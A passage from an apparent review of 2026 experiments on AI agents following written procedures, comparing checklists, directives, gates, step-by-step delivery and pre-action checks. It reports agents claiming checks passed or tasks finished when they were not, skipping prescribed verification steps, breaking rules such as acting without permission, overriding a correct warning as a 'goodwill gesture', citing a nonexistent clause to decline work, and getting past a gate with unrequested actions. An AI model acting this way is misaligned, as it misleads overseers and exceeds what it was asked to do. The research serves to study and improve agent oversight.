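| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |

GPT-5.2 almost never missed a needed reminder, but it gave one in 56% of the cases where none was needed. Some of its advantage over GPT-4o must come from giving reminders more often. That can't explain all of it, because more reasoning greatly improved GPT-5.2's performance when the user made another request and did not increase unnecessary reminders.

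Zhang and colleagues then added unrelated conversation between the fact and the moment to use it. When they asked GPT-4o directly about a fact, such as where the cello was, it answered correctly at least 98% of the time, even after 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). It gave the reminder unprompted over 90% of the time in the shortest conversations but under 40% of the time in the longest. The model could still recall the fact, but nothing in the user's last message prompted it to.

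Explicitly asking for a reminder helped a great deal. On cases like the cello, GPT-4.1 gave 57.4% of the needed reminders when the user only mentioned the fact and 100% when the user also asked for a warning. In conversations of 40,000 tokens, the same request raised the rate from 31.5% to 80.6%. This is encouraging for written procedures, which state their requirements explicitly, though even explicit requests were less effective in the longer conversations.

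### Why agents leave steps out

The fall in reminders over a long conversation resembles human prospective memory failure, but the mechanism is probably different. A person's attention shifts and they forget what they intended to do, while the model's instructions are still in its context but have less influence on what it does next. GPT-4o's drop from 62.9% to 22.3% suggests that a competing request can affect a model much as a radio call affects a pilot.

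Demanding work also makes a model more likely to leave out a later step. Zhang and colleagues had a Qwen3 model solve a competition mathematics problem before it was due to give a reminder. It gave the reminder about 76% of the time after the problems that took the least reasoning and about 40% of the time after those that took the most. Among attempts of similar length, it gave the reminder less often after getting the mathematics wrong (37.8%) than after getting it right (47.1%), so length alone doesn't explain the drop.

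Agents sometimes report a step as done when it isn't. The AgentLens reviews describe agents that claimed all checks had passed when some had failed, and GPT-5.5 sometimes marked a task as finished without reproducing the fault it was supposed to fix. This looks like the Detroit crew's belief that the flaps were set. But a review can't establish whether the agent drew a wrong conclusion or just produced the report that usually ends a task.

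The skipped look-ups in MANTRA look more like shortcuts. The agent gets a request that seems to call for a particular action and takes that action immediately. People do something similar when a strong habit takes over, but an agent hasn't spent years practicing one firm's procedures. One plausible explanation is that developers train models largely on whether they reach the right result, which an agent can often do without the prescribed checks. None of these benchmarks tested that explanation, and only TriggerBench varied a possible cause while keeping the task the same.

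### Whether stronger models omit fewer steps

Stronger models generally do better. On PM-Bench without support, F1 ranged from 42.0% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 78.9% for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.4's best score was 79.1%. The abstract gives the best result as 65.1% for a GPT-5.4 agent, but that figure is the average of all eight models with optional reminders. In AgentLens, Opus 4.7 had the highest instruction score. Size was not the only factor in MANTRA, where Qwen3.6 beat several rivals largely by looking things up consistently. Anand and colleagues think developers could teach this habit to smaller models.

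MANTRA tested only small or inexpensive models, so its failure rates probably overstate how often the best agents skip look-ups. The most recent models in any of these tests are GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer ones since, so the exact rates will soon be out of date. A model that skips fewer steps may also take more unneeded actions, as GPT-5.2 did, so a test that counts only missed steps can make a model look more reliable than it is.

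## Experiments on showing, telling and enforcing a procedure for AI agents

To find out what makes agents skip fewer steps, an experiment has to keep the procedure the same and vary how it is presented or enforced. Two studies from autumn 2026 did this. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang et al., 2026) compared showing an agent which steps were done, telling it what to do next, and blocking its wrong actions. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) compared giving an agent the whole procedure at the start with releasing one step at a time.

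### A purchasing project with traps

In the main test by Zhang and colleagues, an agent manages a purchasing project for a simulated user. A brief lists the steps, such as obtaining an insurance certificate or placing the main equipment order, and their prerequisites. The user then sends 44 messages, asking for steps out of order. Partway through, the user cancels one step and changes the prerequisites for some others.

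Each request has a new work-order number. To carry out a step, the agent books it by writing a line with this number and the step's code from the brief. A program scores the bookings by exact matching, so no model has to judge the replies.

Every project contains six traps. In two, the user asks for a step that isn't ready. In two others, the user brings up a finished step again under a new work-order number, and in another, the user asks about the cancelled step. The agent should book nothing in these five cases. In the sixth, the user orders a redo and gives a reason, and the agent should comply.

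The agent worked with one of four kinds of support:

- With the transcript alone, it had only the brief and the conversation so far.
- With the checklist, software added an accurate list to every user message, showing which steps were done, ready, waiting or cancelled.
- With directives, a separate call to the same model worked out which step the user meant, and the software added one line telling the agent what to do about it.
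- With the gate, the agent got the same directives, and the software also refused any booking that would repeat a finished step without permission, carry out a cancelled one or start one too early.

In one published project, the agent had obtained the insurance certificate at turn 15. At turn 20 the user gave it a new work-order number and told it to sort out the delivery insurance, but did not ask for a redo. Under the brief, each step happens once and the agent should confirm finished work rather than book it again. With the transcript alone, the agent booked the certificate a second time. With the checklist, it wrote that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed", and also booked it again. With the directive, it referred the user to the original work order. With the gate, it also booked nothing new, so the gate had nothing to refuse.

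### Shown, told and enforced

Zhang and colleagues count a project as a success only if the agent gets every booking right. The table gives the results for 10-step projects, with 128 projects in each cell. "Reasoning" means the model works through the problem in writing before each reply.

| Support given to the agent | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning |
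|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript alone | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Directives | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Gate | 98% | 95% | 98% |

The large differences in this table come from small differences per turn. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B handled 91.0% of the scored turns correctly with the transcript alone, 95.6% with the checklist and 99.9% with the gate. A project has sixteen such turns, so errors add up much as they do over a 20-step procedure.

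The agent's 98% score behind the gate reflects the accuracy of the gate's record more than the quality of the agent. A simple program that tries to book every request, with no memory or judgement, scores 99% behind the same gate. The gate therefore prevented bad bookings without making the agent better at recognising them.

The ranking also depends on how one scores replies in which the agent declined a request but still included a booking line. The main, stricter scoring counts these as bookings. If they are counted as refusals instead, the four results for Qwen3-235B without reasoning become 50%, 79%, 90% and 98%. The gate's lead over directives is then no longer statistically significant, and the checklist looks much better. The main scoring is fairer if another program will act on the line automatically, and the second if a person will read the reply.

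Reasoning narrowed the gaps so much that no difference between neighbouring rows in the middle column is statistically significant. But this depended on the sentence in the brief saying that each step happens once. In an earlier version of the test without that sentence, and with a slightly different schedule of requests, the reasoning agent succeeded in only 29% of projects with the transcript alone. When the researchers added the sentence, the stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro, also with reasoning, went from 16 successes in 32 projects to 32 in 32 with no checklist or gate.

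Support had more room to improve results on longer projects with more dependencies. With reasoning enabled, Qwen3-235B completed 63% of these 15-step projects from the transcript alone, 88% with the checklist, 95% with directives and 93% with the gate.

### What the checklist prevented

Most of the failures in this experiment were commission errors, in which the model carried out a finished, cancelled or blocked step. Over 128 ten-step projects with the transcript alone, Qwen3-235B without reasoning made 138 of these errors and failed to carry out a due step 35 times. The checklist reduced the omissions to 0, and from 24 to 1 in the 15-step projects. It was far less effective against commission errors, which account for its modest overall score.

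This result supports using checklists to prevent omissions, but it covers only an easy kind of omission. The user asked for every step, so the agent never had to remember one unprompted, the way a pilot has to remember to set the flaps.

To find out why the checklist didn't stop repeated work, the researchers replayed 248 moments when the user brought up a finished step again, and they changed one thing at a time. Qwen3-235B booked the step again in 21% of replies with the transcript alone, 10% with the checklist and 1% with a directive. In one set of 52 repeats with the transcript alone, 42 replies never mentioned that the step was done. The agent confirmed that the prerequisites were complete and went ahead without checking whether the step was still needed.

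The position of the instructions mattered as much as their content. The checklist had no effect on repeats when the researchers moved it from the user's latest message to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the conversation. Moving the directives there lowered success on the 10-step projects from 84% to 39%. Reason's advice that a reminder should be close to the step in time and place seems to hold for these models too.

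The smaller model failed differently. In 58 of 103 repeats, it wrote that the step was done and then added the booking line anyway. When it had to call a real tool instead of writing a line, it repeated work in only 2% of the replayed cases. Much of its poor score with text alone therefore comes from the test's format.

The checklist's benefit was also less consistent than that of directives or the gate. In a second set of projects, about releasing software, the success rate was 48% with the transcript and 44% with the checklist, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate rose to 78% with directives and 93% with the gate.

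### A list that the agent keeps itself

Zhang and colleagues also had the agent write its own status list. The agent added a line to its reply whenever a step's status changed, and the software showed it the accumulated list at every turn. Although nobody checked the entries, the agent succeeded in 70% of the 10-step projects this way, compared with 55% when it had the accurate checklist. In the 15-step projects the figures were 79% and 59%. The researchers suggest that writing down a status affects a model's behaviour more than reading one.

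The second scoring method, which counts refusals as refusals, largely removes this advantage. The agent's own list scores 81% and the accurate checklist 79% in the 10-step projects, and 80% and 77% in the longer ones. The agent's own list may therefore have made its refusals tidier without improving its decisions. It also didn't stop the agent from repeating finished work. In 44 of 46 repeats, the list already showed the work as done.

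Other evidence does suggest that agents rely heavily on their own earlier words. Erasing the agent's original booking from the replayed conversations raised repeats from 21% to 79%. In a separate test, the software searched the conversation for relevant earlier exchanges and added them word for word to the latest message, which raised success from 38% to 67%. Success was only 43% when a memory program added summaries of the same history instead, although the summaries often included the finished step and its work-order number.

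### When the gate's record is wrong

A gate depends on a record of the task, so errors in that record become errors in the work. Zhang and colleagues randomly corrupted the record during 15-step projects by marking steps as done or not done and deleting dependencies.

| Average number of errors put into the record per project | Projects completed correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 0.8 | 72% |
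| 2.0 | 41% |
| 6.5 | 6% |

Marking an unfinished step as done did the most harm, ruining all twelve projects in which it was the only error. In most of the damaged projects, the agent left the step out because the software showed it as done, and the gate didn't have to refuse a booking.

Ordinary changes in wording are a more realistic danger than several random errors per project, which is more than a well-built system should produce. When requests used the test's standard phrases, the software identified the right step every time. After another model reworded the requests, the software was still right about 98% of the time, but success fell from 92% to 58% with directives and from 100% to 78% with the gate. The transcript and checklist results barely changed. The software often matched "the major equipment acquisition" to a neighbouring step, such as one already finished. The agent usually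 understood the phrase correctly when it had only the transcript, so the directive introduced the error.

Even when nobody had damaged the record, the agent left out 68 due steps across 1,280 gated projects. In 35 cases the software had wrongly recorded the step as blocked. In 17 the agent declined a step the software had instructed it to carry out, and in nine of those it cited a "project terminated" clause that didn't exist. In the other 16 it booked the wrong code or number.

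A refusal can also leave the user with a false report. In one test with the smaller model, the agent learned of a refusal only at the next turn, so its replies made 70 of 86 refused bookings look completed. When the software reported the refusal before the agent finished replying, none of 89 refused bookings looked completed. Success rates stayed the same.

Zhang and colleagues then rebuilt the test with real tools that changed files. Qwen3-235B completed 34% of projects with the transcript, 62% with the checklist, 96% with directives and 98% with the gate. The gate never blocked an action, so the 98% must have been due almost entirely to the directives. The smaller model got past its gate when asked for a step that wasn't ready, by carrying out the missing prerequisites first. Each action was legitimate when it happened, but the user hadn't asked for the prerequisites. A stricter gate that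 allowed only the requested step raised success from 88% to 96%, but with 50 projects that difference could be due to chance.

### An airline's rules and a week of errands

The purchasing projects suit a gate well because the record usually shows whether an action is right. Two existing benchmarks were a harder test. The first was the airline part of τ²-bench, where the booking system doesn't enforce the airline's cancellation rules. A model converted the airline's policy into rules that software could check before each write action. Qwen3-235B made 100 runs with each kind of support.

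| Support given to the agent | Runs passed | Write actions that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the written policy | 39% | 26 |
| What the rules allow, shown with each record | 52% | 4 |
| A warning that the agent can override | 49% | 8 |
| Gate | 54% | 0 |

The gate produced a gain of 15 points (confidence interval 4 to 26) and was the only version that stopped every rule-breaking write, but the pass rates of the three supported versions are too close to tell apart. The agent received 30 warnings and repeated nine of the flagged calls, eight of which still broke a rule. In one case, the customer claimed that a colleague had promised a cancellation, and the agent went ahead as a "goodwill gesture". So an AI agent, like a person, can override a correct alert for a bad reason.

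The gate made no clear difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which passed 73.0% of runs without it and 75.5% with it. This model attempted a write that the rules could catch in only 3.5% of runs, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B. It mostly made errors within actions that the policy allowed, such as choosing the wrong flight. A gate's value depends on how often an agent makes errors that the gate can detect, and model size was a poor guide to that.

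Zhang and colleagues corrected the rules against the benchmark's own solutions, and the corrected rules blocked none of the 49 correct write actions. A new set that a model generated from the same policy, without those corrections, blocked 10 of the 49. The researchers attribute most of these false alarms to variation between one conversion of the policy into rules and the next, so a company can't assume that a model will turn its policy into sound rules on the first attempt.

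The second benchmark was PM-Bench, the simulated week of errands, where the agent must recognise when each task is due. The software kept a record of every task and its cue. One gate blocked an action unless a model judged its task to be due, and another blocked an action only if the record listed its task as finished or cancelled. The table gives the average F1 score over four runs.

| Support given to the agent | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
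|---|---|---|
| Transcript alone | 67% | 63% |
| List that the agent keeps | 71% | 66% |
| Checklist that the software keeps | 77% | 72% |
| Directives | 71% | 72% |
| Gate based on whether a task is due | 70% | 55% |
| Gate based on finished and cancelled tasks | 72% | 66% |

The checklist was clearly the best support for Qwen3-235B. It reduced false alarms from about eight per run to one, presumably because the agent could see what each task was waiting for. But it didn't make the agent look for hidden cues, and the agent still missed all 15 tasks whose cues were in sources other than the clock. Directives prompted more look-ups and reduced missed tasks from 42% to 25%, but they also increased false alarms because the agent followed wrong directives as readily as right ones.

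The gate did worst with the smaller model, which recognised only 37% of due tasks when it acted as the judge. The gate blocked about 22 actions per run, 17 of which were due, and enforcing this model's poor judgements was worse than leaving the agent alone. All these runs used the same simulated week, and the researchers chose the keywords for updating the record knowing that week's wording, so the checklist may do less well on unfamiliar material.

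### One step at a time

Schabert and Peters tested an AI version of read-do using SOP-Bench, whose written procedures cover jobs such as classifying dangerous goods and handling customer complaints. Four open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, completed 15,475 trials across 13 of these jobs. In one condition, the agent had the whole procedure in its system prompt. In the other, the agent called a tool to get one instruction, carried it out and reported the result before receiving the next.

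An agent counted as following the procedure if it called at least half of the expected tools. Adherence rose significantly for all four models, but the effect on accuracy varied. The table covers 12 of the jobs.

| Model | Followed the procedure, whole text | Followed the procedure, one step at a time | Change in all correct answers | Change in correct answers that followed the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
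| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | +2.3 points | +6.5 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | −2.5 points | +0.4 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | −4.7 points | −2.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | −3.8 points | −1.7 points |

The small model, Ministral, improved most on the last measure, from 61.0% to 67.5%. Its total number of correct answers barely changed, so roughly two-thirds of this gain came from replacing shortcuts with answers that followed the procedure. The three larger models gave slightly fewer correct answers overall.

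Calling half of the expected tools is a lenient standard. When Schabert and Peters required all of them, the result reversed for two models, with adherence falling from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. They argue that the stricter measure is unreliable because SOP-Bench doesn't specify which tools each case needs. Estimating the list from successful runs favours whichever condition those runs came from. The objection is fair, but it leaves open whether the larger models carried out more complete procedures. Neither measure covers the order of the calls or whether the agent used the results.

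The method that Schabert and Peters call enforcement works more like a required sign-off. The software releases the next step when the agent reports that it has finished the current one, without independently checking the report. The agents in the experiment rarely reported unfinished steps as finished, but they had nothing to gain by doing so.

The results behind these averages also varied widely between jobs. Averaged over the models, correct answers that followed the procedure rose by 39.8 points in detecting fake traffic, where agents given the whole text had often abandoned the procedure. They fell by 21.6 points in classifying videos, where the right step depends on earlier findings and it helps to see later steps. Software can handle some of these decisions by choosing the branch itself. *Beyond IVR* (2026), a customer-support benchmark, describes a controller that reads each tool's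 result, selects the next part of the procedure and replaces the agent's instructions and tools to match.

Some features of the experiment favoured the step-by-step version. Schabert, who works at Amazon Web Services, and Peters used records from step-by-step pilot runs to correct errors in the procedures, and the pilots used the same tasks as the final test. Both conditions received the corrected text, but they did not search the whole-text runs for errors in the same way. Step-by-step delivery cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much as providing the whole text, mainly because the agent reprocessed the growing conversation at every step.

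How the procedure was written mattered more than how it was delivered. In a preliminary test, DeepSeek V3.2 gave correct answers in 61% of trials with the original procedures and 83% after Schabert and Peters rewrote them to specify the exact tool for each step, the thresholds for each decision and how to handle unusual cases. In early trials, adding only words such as "MUST" made almost no difference.

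### Right answers without the procedure

The clearest evidence for checking the process comes from a task in which the agent vets businesses that want to become customers. Each model handled 90 cases under each condition.

| Model | Correct, whole text | Of these, without the prescribed checks | Correct, one step at a time | Of these, without the prescribed checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 (44%) | 39 | 3 (8%) |
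| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 (49%) | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 (31%) | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 (48%) | 54 | 0 |

When the models had the whole procedure in their instructions, they reached 31% to 49% of their correct answers without the prescribed checks. Schabert and Peters say that the agents used no verification tools in these cases, but the researchers' measure would also include an agent that used fewer than half of the tools. Giving the models one step at a time almost eliminated these unchecked answers, but it didn't turn most of them into properly checked correct answers. Across the four models, the total number of correct answers fell from 259 to 178, while the number that followed the procedure rose only from 147 to 175.

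A company would prefer the first method if it cares only about the score, but the second if it has to show a regulator that it vetted each customer. An agent that takes the shortcut of guessing from the details of an application may also miss a fraudulent business that looks normal on paper, even if it does well on typical cases.

A shortcut can occasionally give the right answer when the procedure is wrong. Schabert and Peters excluded a warehouse job because its barcode tool gave the wrong result in 41% of cases. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 57% when it was given the whole procedure, because it read the answer from the case data instead of using the tool, and 45% when it followed the steps. Strict delivery made it repeat the tool's mistakes. A person following a faulty checklist can also repeat its mistakes, but may notice that the barcode matches despite the tool's result.

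*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for cases where an agent reaches the correct final state by breaking mandatory rules. These also occur with newer, more capable models. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents acted on behalf of patients in long simulated cases. They achieved every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke a procedural rule in 254 of those 921, most often by acting without a necessary permission. Claude Opus 5 had the highest completion rate, 81.6%, and broke a rule in 36% of its completed runs. Overall, agents broke a rule in 11% of completed runs in easy cases and 45% in hard ones.

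A total count of rule violations is not very informative unless it separates those that could change an outcome from those that only break a format. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with perfect τ²-bench scores and found many in which the agent messaged the customer and made a tool call at the same time, which the instructions forbade. This is usually harmless. In 11 other instances, the agent skipped a required calculator and did the arithmetic itself, which is riskier even when the answer is right.

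### How far the two studies agree

Both studies found that telling an agent its current step works better than relying on it to find its place in a long text. Zhang and colleagues used directives, while Schabert and Peters withheld the later steps. This helped most where agents often lost track without support, and helped little or did harm where they already managed well. Both studies also found that under stronger control, the result depends more on the person or system that wrote the procedure and keeps the record.

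The experiments differ in how much accuracy improved, but they didn't measure the same thing. In the purchasing projects, repeating a finished step counted as a failure, so better control of the steps directly raised the score. In SOP-Bench, an agent could skip the procedure and still answer correctly, so preventing such skips could lower the score.

Schabert and Peters can't tell which part of their method made the difference. Step-by-step delivery gave the agent shorter instructions, hid the later steps, and added advice such as treating an empty result from a tool as a success. *Compile, Then Page* (2026) tests the effect of hiding separately by marking the current part of a banking procedure while leaving the rest visible. For strong models, marking alone produced most of the improvement in refusing requests that the rules forbid, and hiding the other parts added less. If the result carries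 over to other procedures, developers could highlight the current step and still let the agent look ahead, which might avoid the losses on jobs like video classification.

No one seems to have independently replicated either experiment so far. Neither tested its forms of support on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and Zhang and colleagues ran their strongest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on only 32 projects per condition. DeepSeek's perfect score with reasoning and a clear rule suggests that the best models may need little help with a project of this size. Claude Opus 5's record in the harder patient cases suggests that they still need help with other tasks, but *BABA-Bench* didn't test whether a checklist, a directive or a gate would have stopped Opus 5 from breaking the rules.

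## Experiments on checks that run before an agent's action takes effect

Zhang and colleagues tested a gate that compared each booking with a record of the project. A check can also examine the proposed action itself. Developers have built such checks using fixed code, formal rules about the agent's earlier tool calls, or a second model as a judge. Experiments from 2026 measured how many bad actions these checks stopped and how much correct work they blocked.

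### Fixed code for shell commands

An agent can recover from a wrong action more easily if it gets an error message. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) therefore distinguishes three outcomes. In a success, the action has the intended effect. In a clean failure, the system refuses the action or reports an error, so the agent knows to try again. In a silent failure, the action has the wrong effect and there is no error message, so the agent's later steps build on the mistake.

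Althoubi's first check examines shell commands in three steps, without using a language model:

1. The shell parses the command without running it, and the check rejects the command if the syntax is invalid.
2. The check looks for the program that the command names and rejects the command if the computer doesn't have it.
3. The check compares each option in the command, such as "--all", with the options in the program's help text. If it can't extract any options from the help text, it lets the command through.

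The test set had 9,930 commands for 482 programs. One-fifth were valid commands from a human-maintained collection. Althoubi made the rest by altering valid commands so that they had invalid syntax, a non-existent program or an invalid option.

The check caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The first two steps alone caught half of the invalid commands and flagged no valid ones. All 198 false alarms came from the third step, where the check failed to find real options in the help text.

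The first two steps' perfect record is less impressive than it sounds. The tests that labelled commands invalid used the same shell parser and program lookup method as the check, although Althoubi describes them as independent of it. Commands with these errors also normally produce an error message when run, so most would have failed cleanly without the check. Checking first helps mainly when a line chains several commands, because the first may change something before the second fails.

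### When invalid commands are rare

In Althoubi's test, 97.5% of the commands that the check flagged really were invalid. This share is called precision, and it depends heavily on how common invalid commands are. Suppose that a share *b* of all commands is invalid, and that the check catches a share *r* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the valid ones. Then:

**precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))**

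In the test set, 80% of the commands were invalid, so precision was 0.766 / (0.766 + 0.020), or 97.5%. A competent agent makes far fewer errors. If 10 commands in 1,000 are invalid, the same check correctly flags about 10 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 990, which is 99, so only about 9% of its flags are correct.

| Version of the check | Invalid commands caught, out of 10 | Valid commands flagged, out of 990 |
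|---|---|---|
| All three steps | about 10 | 99 |
| All three steps, ignoring the most ambiguous options | about 10 | 69 |
| Syntax and program only | 5 | 0 |

The second version seems to reduce false alarms without missing more invalid commands, but the test couldn't have shown extra misses because none of its invalid commands contained an ambiguous option.

The little evidence on real agents suggests that invalid commands are uncommon. Althoubi collected 42 commands from one of Anthropic's Claude models, and all of them were valid. If those are typical, the share of invalid commands is probably below 7%. Even at 7%, more than half of the commands flagged as invalid would be valid.

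After a false alarm, the agent has to use another turn on a command that was already correct. The check takes only about 2.55 milliseconds, but 99 unnecessary turns from a large model take far longer. Althoubi's solution is to block a command only if it fails one of the first two steps, and to treat a suspicious option as a warning that the agent can ignore. This would have avoided blocking any valid command in the test. However, the agent may also ignore correct warnings, as one agent did in the airline test by Zhang and colleagues.

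### Edits placed by line number

Silent failures are a much greater danger when an agent edits a file. Suppose an agent reads a program and decides to replace lines 10 to 20, but somebody inserts a line near the top before the edit goes through. The agent then overwrites the wrong lines, and the editing tool reports success. The Pan Am crew in Alaska had a similar problem because the flap setting changed after they had checked it.

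Althoubi tested 640 edits to 224 Python files. He determined the correct result of each edit in advance, then shifted the file's lines or changed its indentation before applying the edit. After a shift of one line, edits placed by line number silently damaged 99.1% of the files. Edits that named the function to replace went wrong in 12.7% of cases even when the file had not changed, because some files contained two functions with the same name.

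Edits that quote the text they replace are much safer. A tool that requires an exact match rejects the edit if it can't find one. This method produced no silent failures, but only 17.6% of edits to the altered files succeeded. Accepting close matches raised the success rate to 97.7%, while 2.3% of edits failed silently. Among edits that changed several parts of a file at once, 39% failed silently with close matching.

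The quotation alone doesn't fully prevent misplaced edits. When the tool used the first match instead of refusing the edit if the quoted text appeared more than once, about 2% of edits silently went to the wrong place.

Althoubi therefore built a more cautious tool. It looks for a single exact match, then for a single match that differs only in spacing. If it finds neither, it accepts the closest match only when that match is at least 90% similar and clearly better than the next candidate. The tool made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it successfully applied only 51% of the single edits to altered files. An agent can usually reread the file and try again, so the refusals are acceptable when silent damage would be serious.

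Fixed code of this kind can check whether an action is valid and unambiguous, but not whether it is a good idea. The call that deleted PocketOS's database, for example, was valid. A command checker also can't catch omissions, because it only examines the commands the agent proposes.

### Formal rules over the history of calls

A check that keeps a record of earlier calls can catch some omissions. ContrAgent, the system that enforces rules such as "no refund before approval", compares each proposed call with everything the agent has done in the session. When it blocks a call, it sends the agent a message with the rule the call would break and, if possible, what to do first.

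Xiao and colleagues tested it on SOPBench (Li and colleagues, 2025), a different benchmark from the similarly named one that Schabert and Peters used. It covers seven customer-service settings, including a bank, a hospital and a library. The procedure allows what the customer wants in some tasks and forbids it in others, and the agent should do it only when it is allowed. The table gives average results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, with 40 tasks in each setting.

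| Support given to the agent | Completed the task when the procedure allowed it | Avoided the action when the procedure forbade it |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Both the written procedure and the judge made the agent safer mainly by making it do less, and the effect grew with the length of the procedure. With the procedure in its prompt, the agent completed 87% of the permitted tasks when there were one or two constraints, but only 18% when there were ten or more. With a judge, its completion rate fell from 68% to 6%. ContrAgent completed at least 77% however long the procedure was.

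ContrAgent's success at preventing forbidden actions also depended less on the quality of the agent. With a weaker version of Gemini, ContrAgent still prevented 98% of them, while the prompted procedure prevented only 45%. But the weaker agent completed only 68% of the permitted tasks under the same rules, because blocking a wrong call doesn't enable an agent to find the right one.

This test was unusually favourable to formal rules because SOPBench supplies each procedure as an explicit set of linked conditions, and Xiao and colleagues compiled their rules from that structure. Company manuals are rarely so clearly structured. Two of the three researchers also work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

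In a second test, Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, and the same rules flagged only about 75% of the unsafe runs. The rules caught 55% of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although ContrAgent had prevented 98% of the forbidden actions when that model ran live. The researchers attribute the misses to violations that the rules don't cover. But the rules wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the safe runs for 19 of the 23 models, and 4.5% for the worst model.

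### Checking the plan before the actions

A gate can't force an agent to do something later, such as sending a confirmation after a refund. Checking the agent's plan can help with this, because the plan includes the later steps. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, describe a system that works in four stages:

1. People and a language model turn the written policy into formal rules, which people then correct.
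2. For each request, the agent writes a plan that includes every branch it might take.
3. A theorem prover, which is software that checks logical arguments, tests whether every path through the plan obeys the rules. If not, the agent gets up to eight attempts to repair it.
4. The agent carries out the task with the plan in view, while a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule.

In one example, Soteria rejects a plan for cancelling a flight before the agent has called any tools. The plan is to look up the reservation, check that the customer booked within the last 24 hours and then cancel. It leaves out another check the policy requires, that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip.

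The same method can require a step after the action. In one set of file and document tasks, the rules require an agent to read a file back after writing it. Soteria enforces this on every path that ends in success, and at the end of the task it checks that the agent has done every required read.

He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Tasks | Completed without checks | Completed without checks and without breaking a rule | Completed with Soteria | Cost per task, without and with Soteria |
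|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32, $0.80 |
| Shop | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37, $0.64 |
| Files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97, $0.43 |

No agent using Soteria broke a rule. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the monitor enforced the same rules that the researchers used for scoring. They also corrected and added rules while auditing the results. The result therefore means that the agents obeyed the final set of rules, which may still differ from the policy's intent.

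Without checks, Opus completed 13 of the 43 file tasks but followed all the rules in only five. With Soteria, it completed eight. This is better for someone who needs the procedure followed, but worse for someone who only needs the files, because a file may be correct even if the agent never read it back.

Most of the reduction in violations came from the monitor. In a separate test on the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini broke 13 rules with an unchecked plan, 10 with a checked plan, and 12 when it could also build its plans from tested parts. Adding the monitor reduced the number to zero. For Gemini 3 Flash, the corresponding counts were 27, 24, 22 and zero. An agent can depart from a correct plan, just as a crew can skip an item on a good checklist.

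### A judge with a list of questions

Formal rules work best on facts in the log. They can't easily determine whether a customer asked for a cancellation or only asked what one would cost. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, which checks the facts with code and the conversation with a model.

JevAct needs preparation, which the paper calls policy compilation. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the company's policy and writes yes-or-no questions about each write action, such as whether the customer confirmed the details. It also writes a logical rule that combines the answers, because a plain list of questions can't express some policies. An airline might allow a cancellation if any one of four conditions holds. The model also writes code for anything that needs arithmetic or a comparison of dates.

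The questions go to a smaller model called Kev, which gives a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. The researchers dropped any question that Kev confidently answered with "violation" on more than 10% of the logged calls, because they assumed real violations are rarer than that. This removed 17 of the 86 airline questions.

When the agent proposes a write action, the check takes place as follows:

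1. The code looks for violations in the records that the agent has retrieved.
2. Kev answers the questions from the conversation. An answer counts as "no" only if Kev puts the probability of "yes" at 5% or less.
3. If the code finds a violation or the logical rule isn't satisfied, JevAct discards the proposal and tells the agent what was wrong.
4. The agent can revise a write action twice. The next proposal then goes through without a check.

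The limit on revisions keeps a mistaken check from blocking the agent forever. It also means JevAct isn't strictly a gate, because an agent that keeps proposing a wrong action will eventually carry it out.

JevAct uses a checklist for another common error, giving up too early. When an agent in the telecom tasks tries to transfer the customer to a human, or tells the customer nothing more can be done, Kev goes through the troubleshooting steps for the customer's problem. A step counts as settled if the agent tried it, found that it wasn't needed or ruled it out. If a required step is still open, the agent gets one chance to go back to it.

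The instructions for writing this checklist sensibly require the agent not to treat a condition as ruled out just because nobody has discussed it. Otherwise, the agent could judge a step such as turning on roaming unnecessary because the customer never mentioned being abroad. The checklist also partly avoids the problem of enforcing later steps by attaching them to an action the agent must take to stop.

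### Large gains on one set of tasks

The researchers compared each agent with and without JevAct on the telecom and airline parts of τ²-bench. The table shows pass^3, the share of tasks the agent completed in all three runs.

| Agent | Telecom, without | Telecom, with | Airline, without | Airline, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 17.5% | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 31.6% | not tested | not tested |
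| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.5% | 80.7% | 72.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.6% | 82.5% | not tested | not tested |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.1% | 34.2% | 48.0% | 44.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.9% | 51.8% | 42.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.9% | 81.6% | 74.0% | 76.0% |
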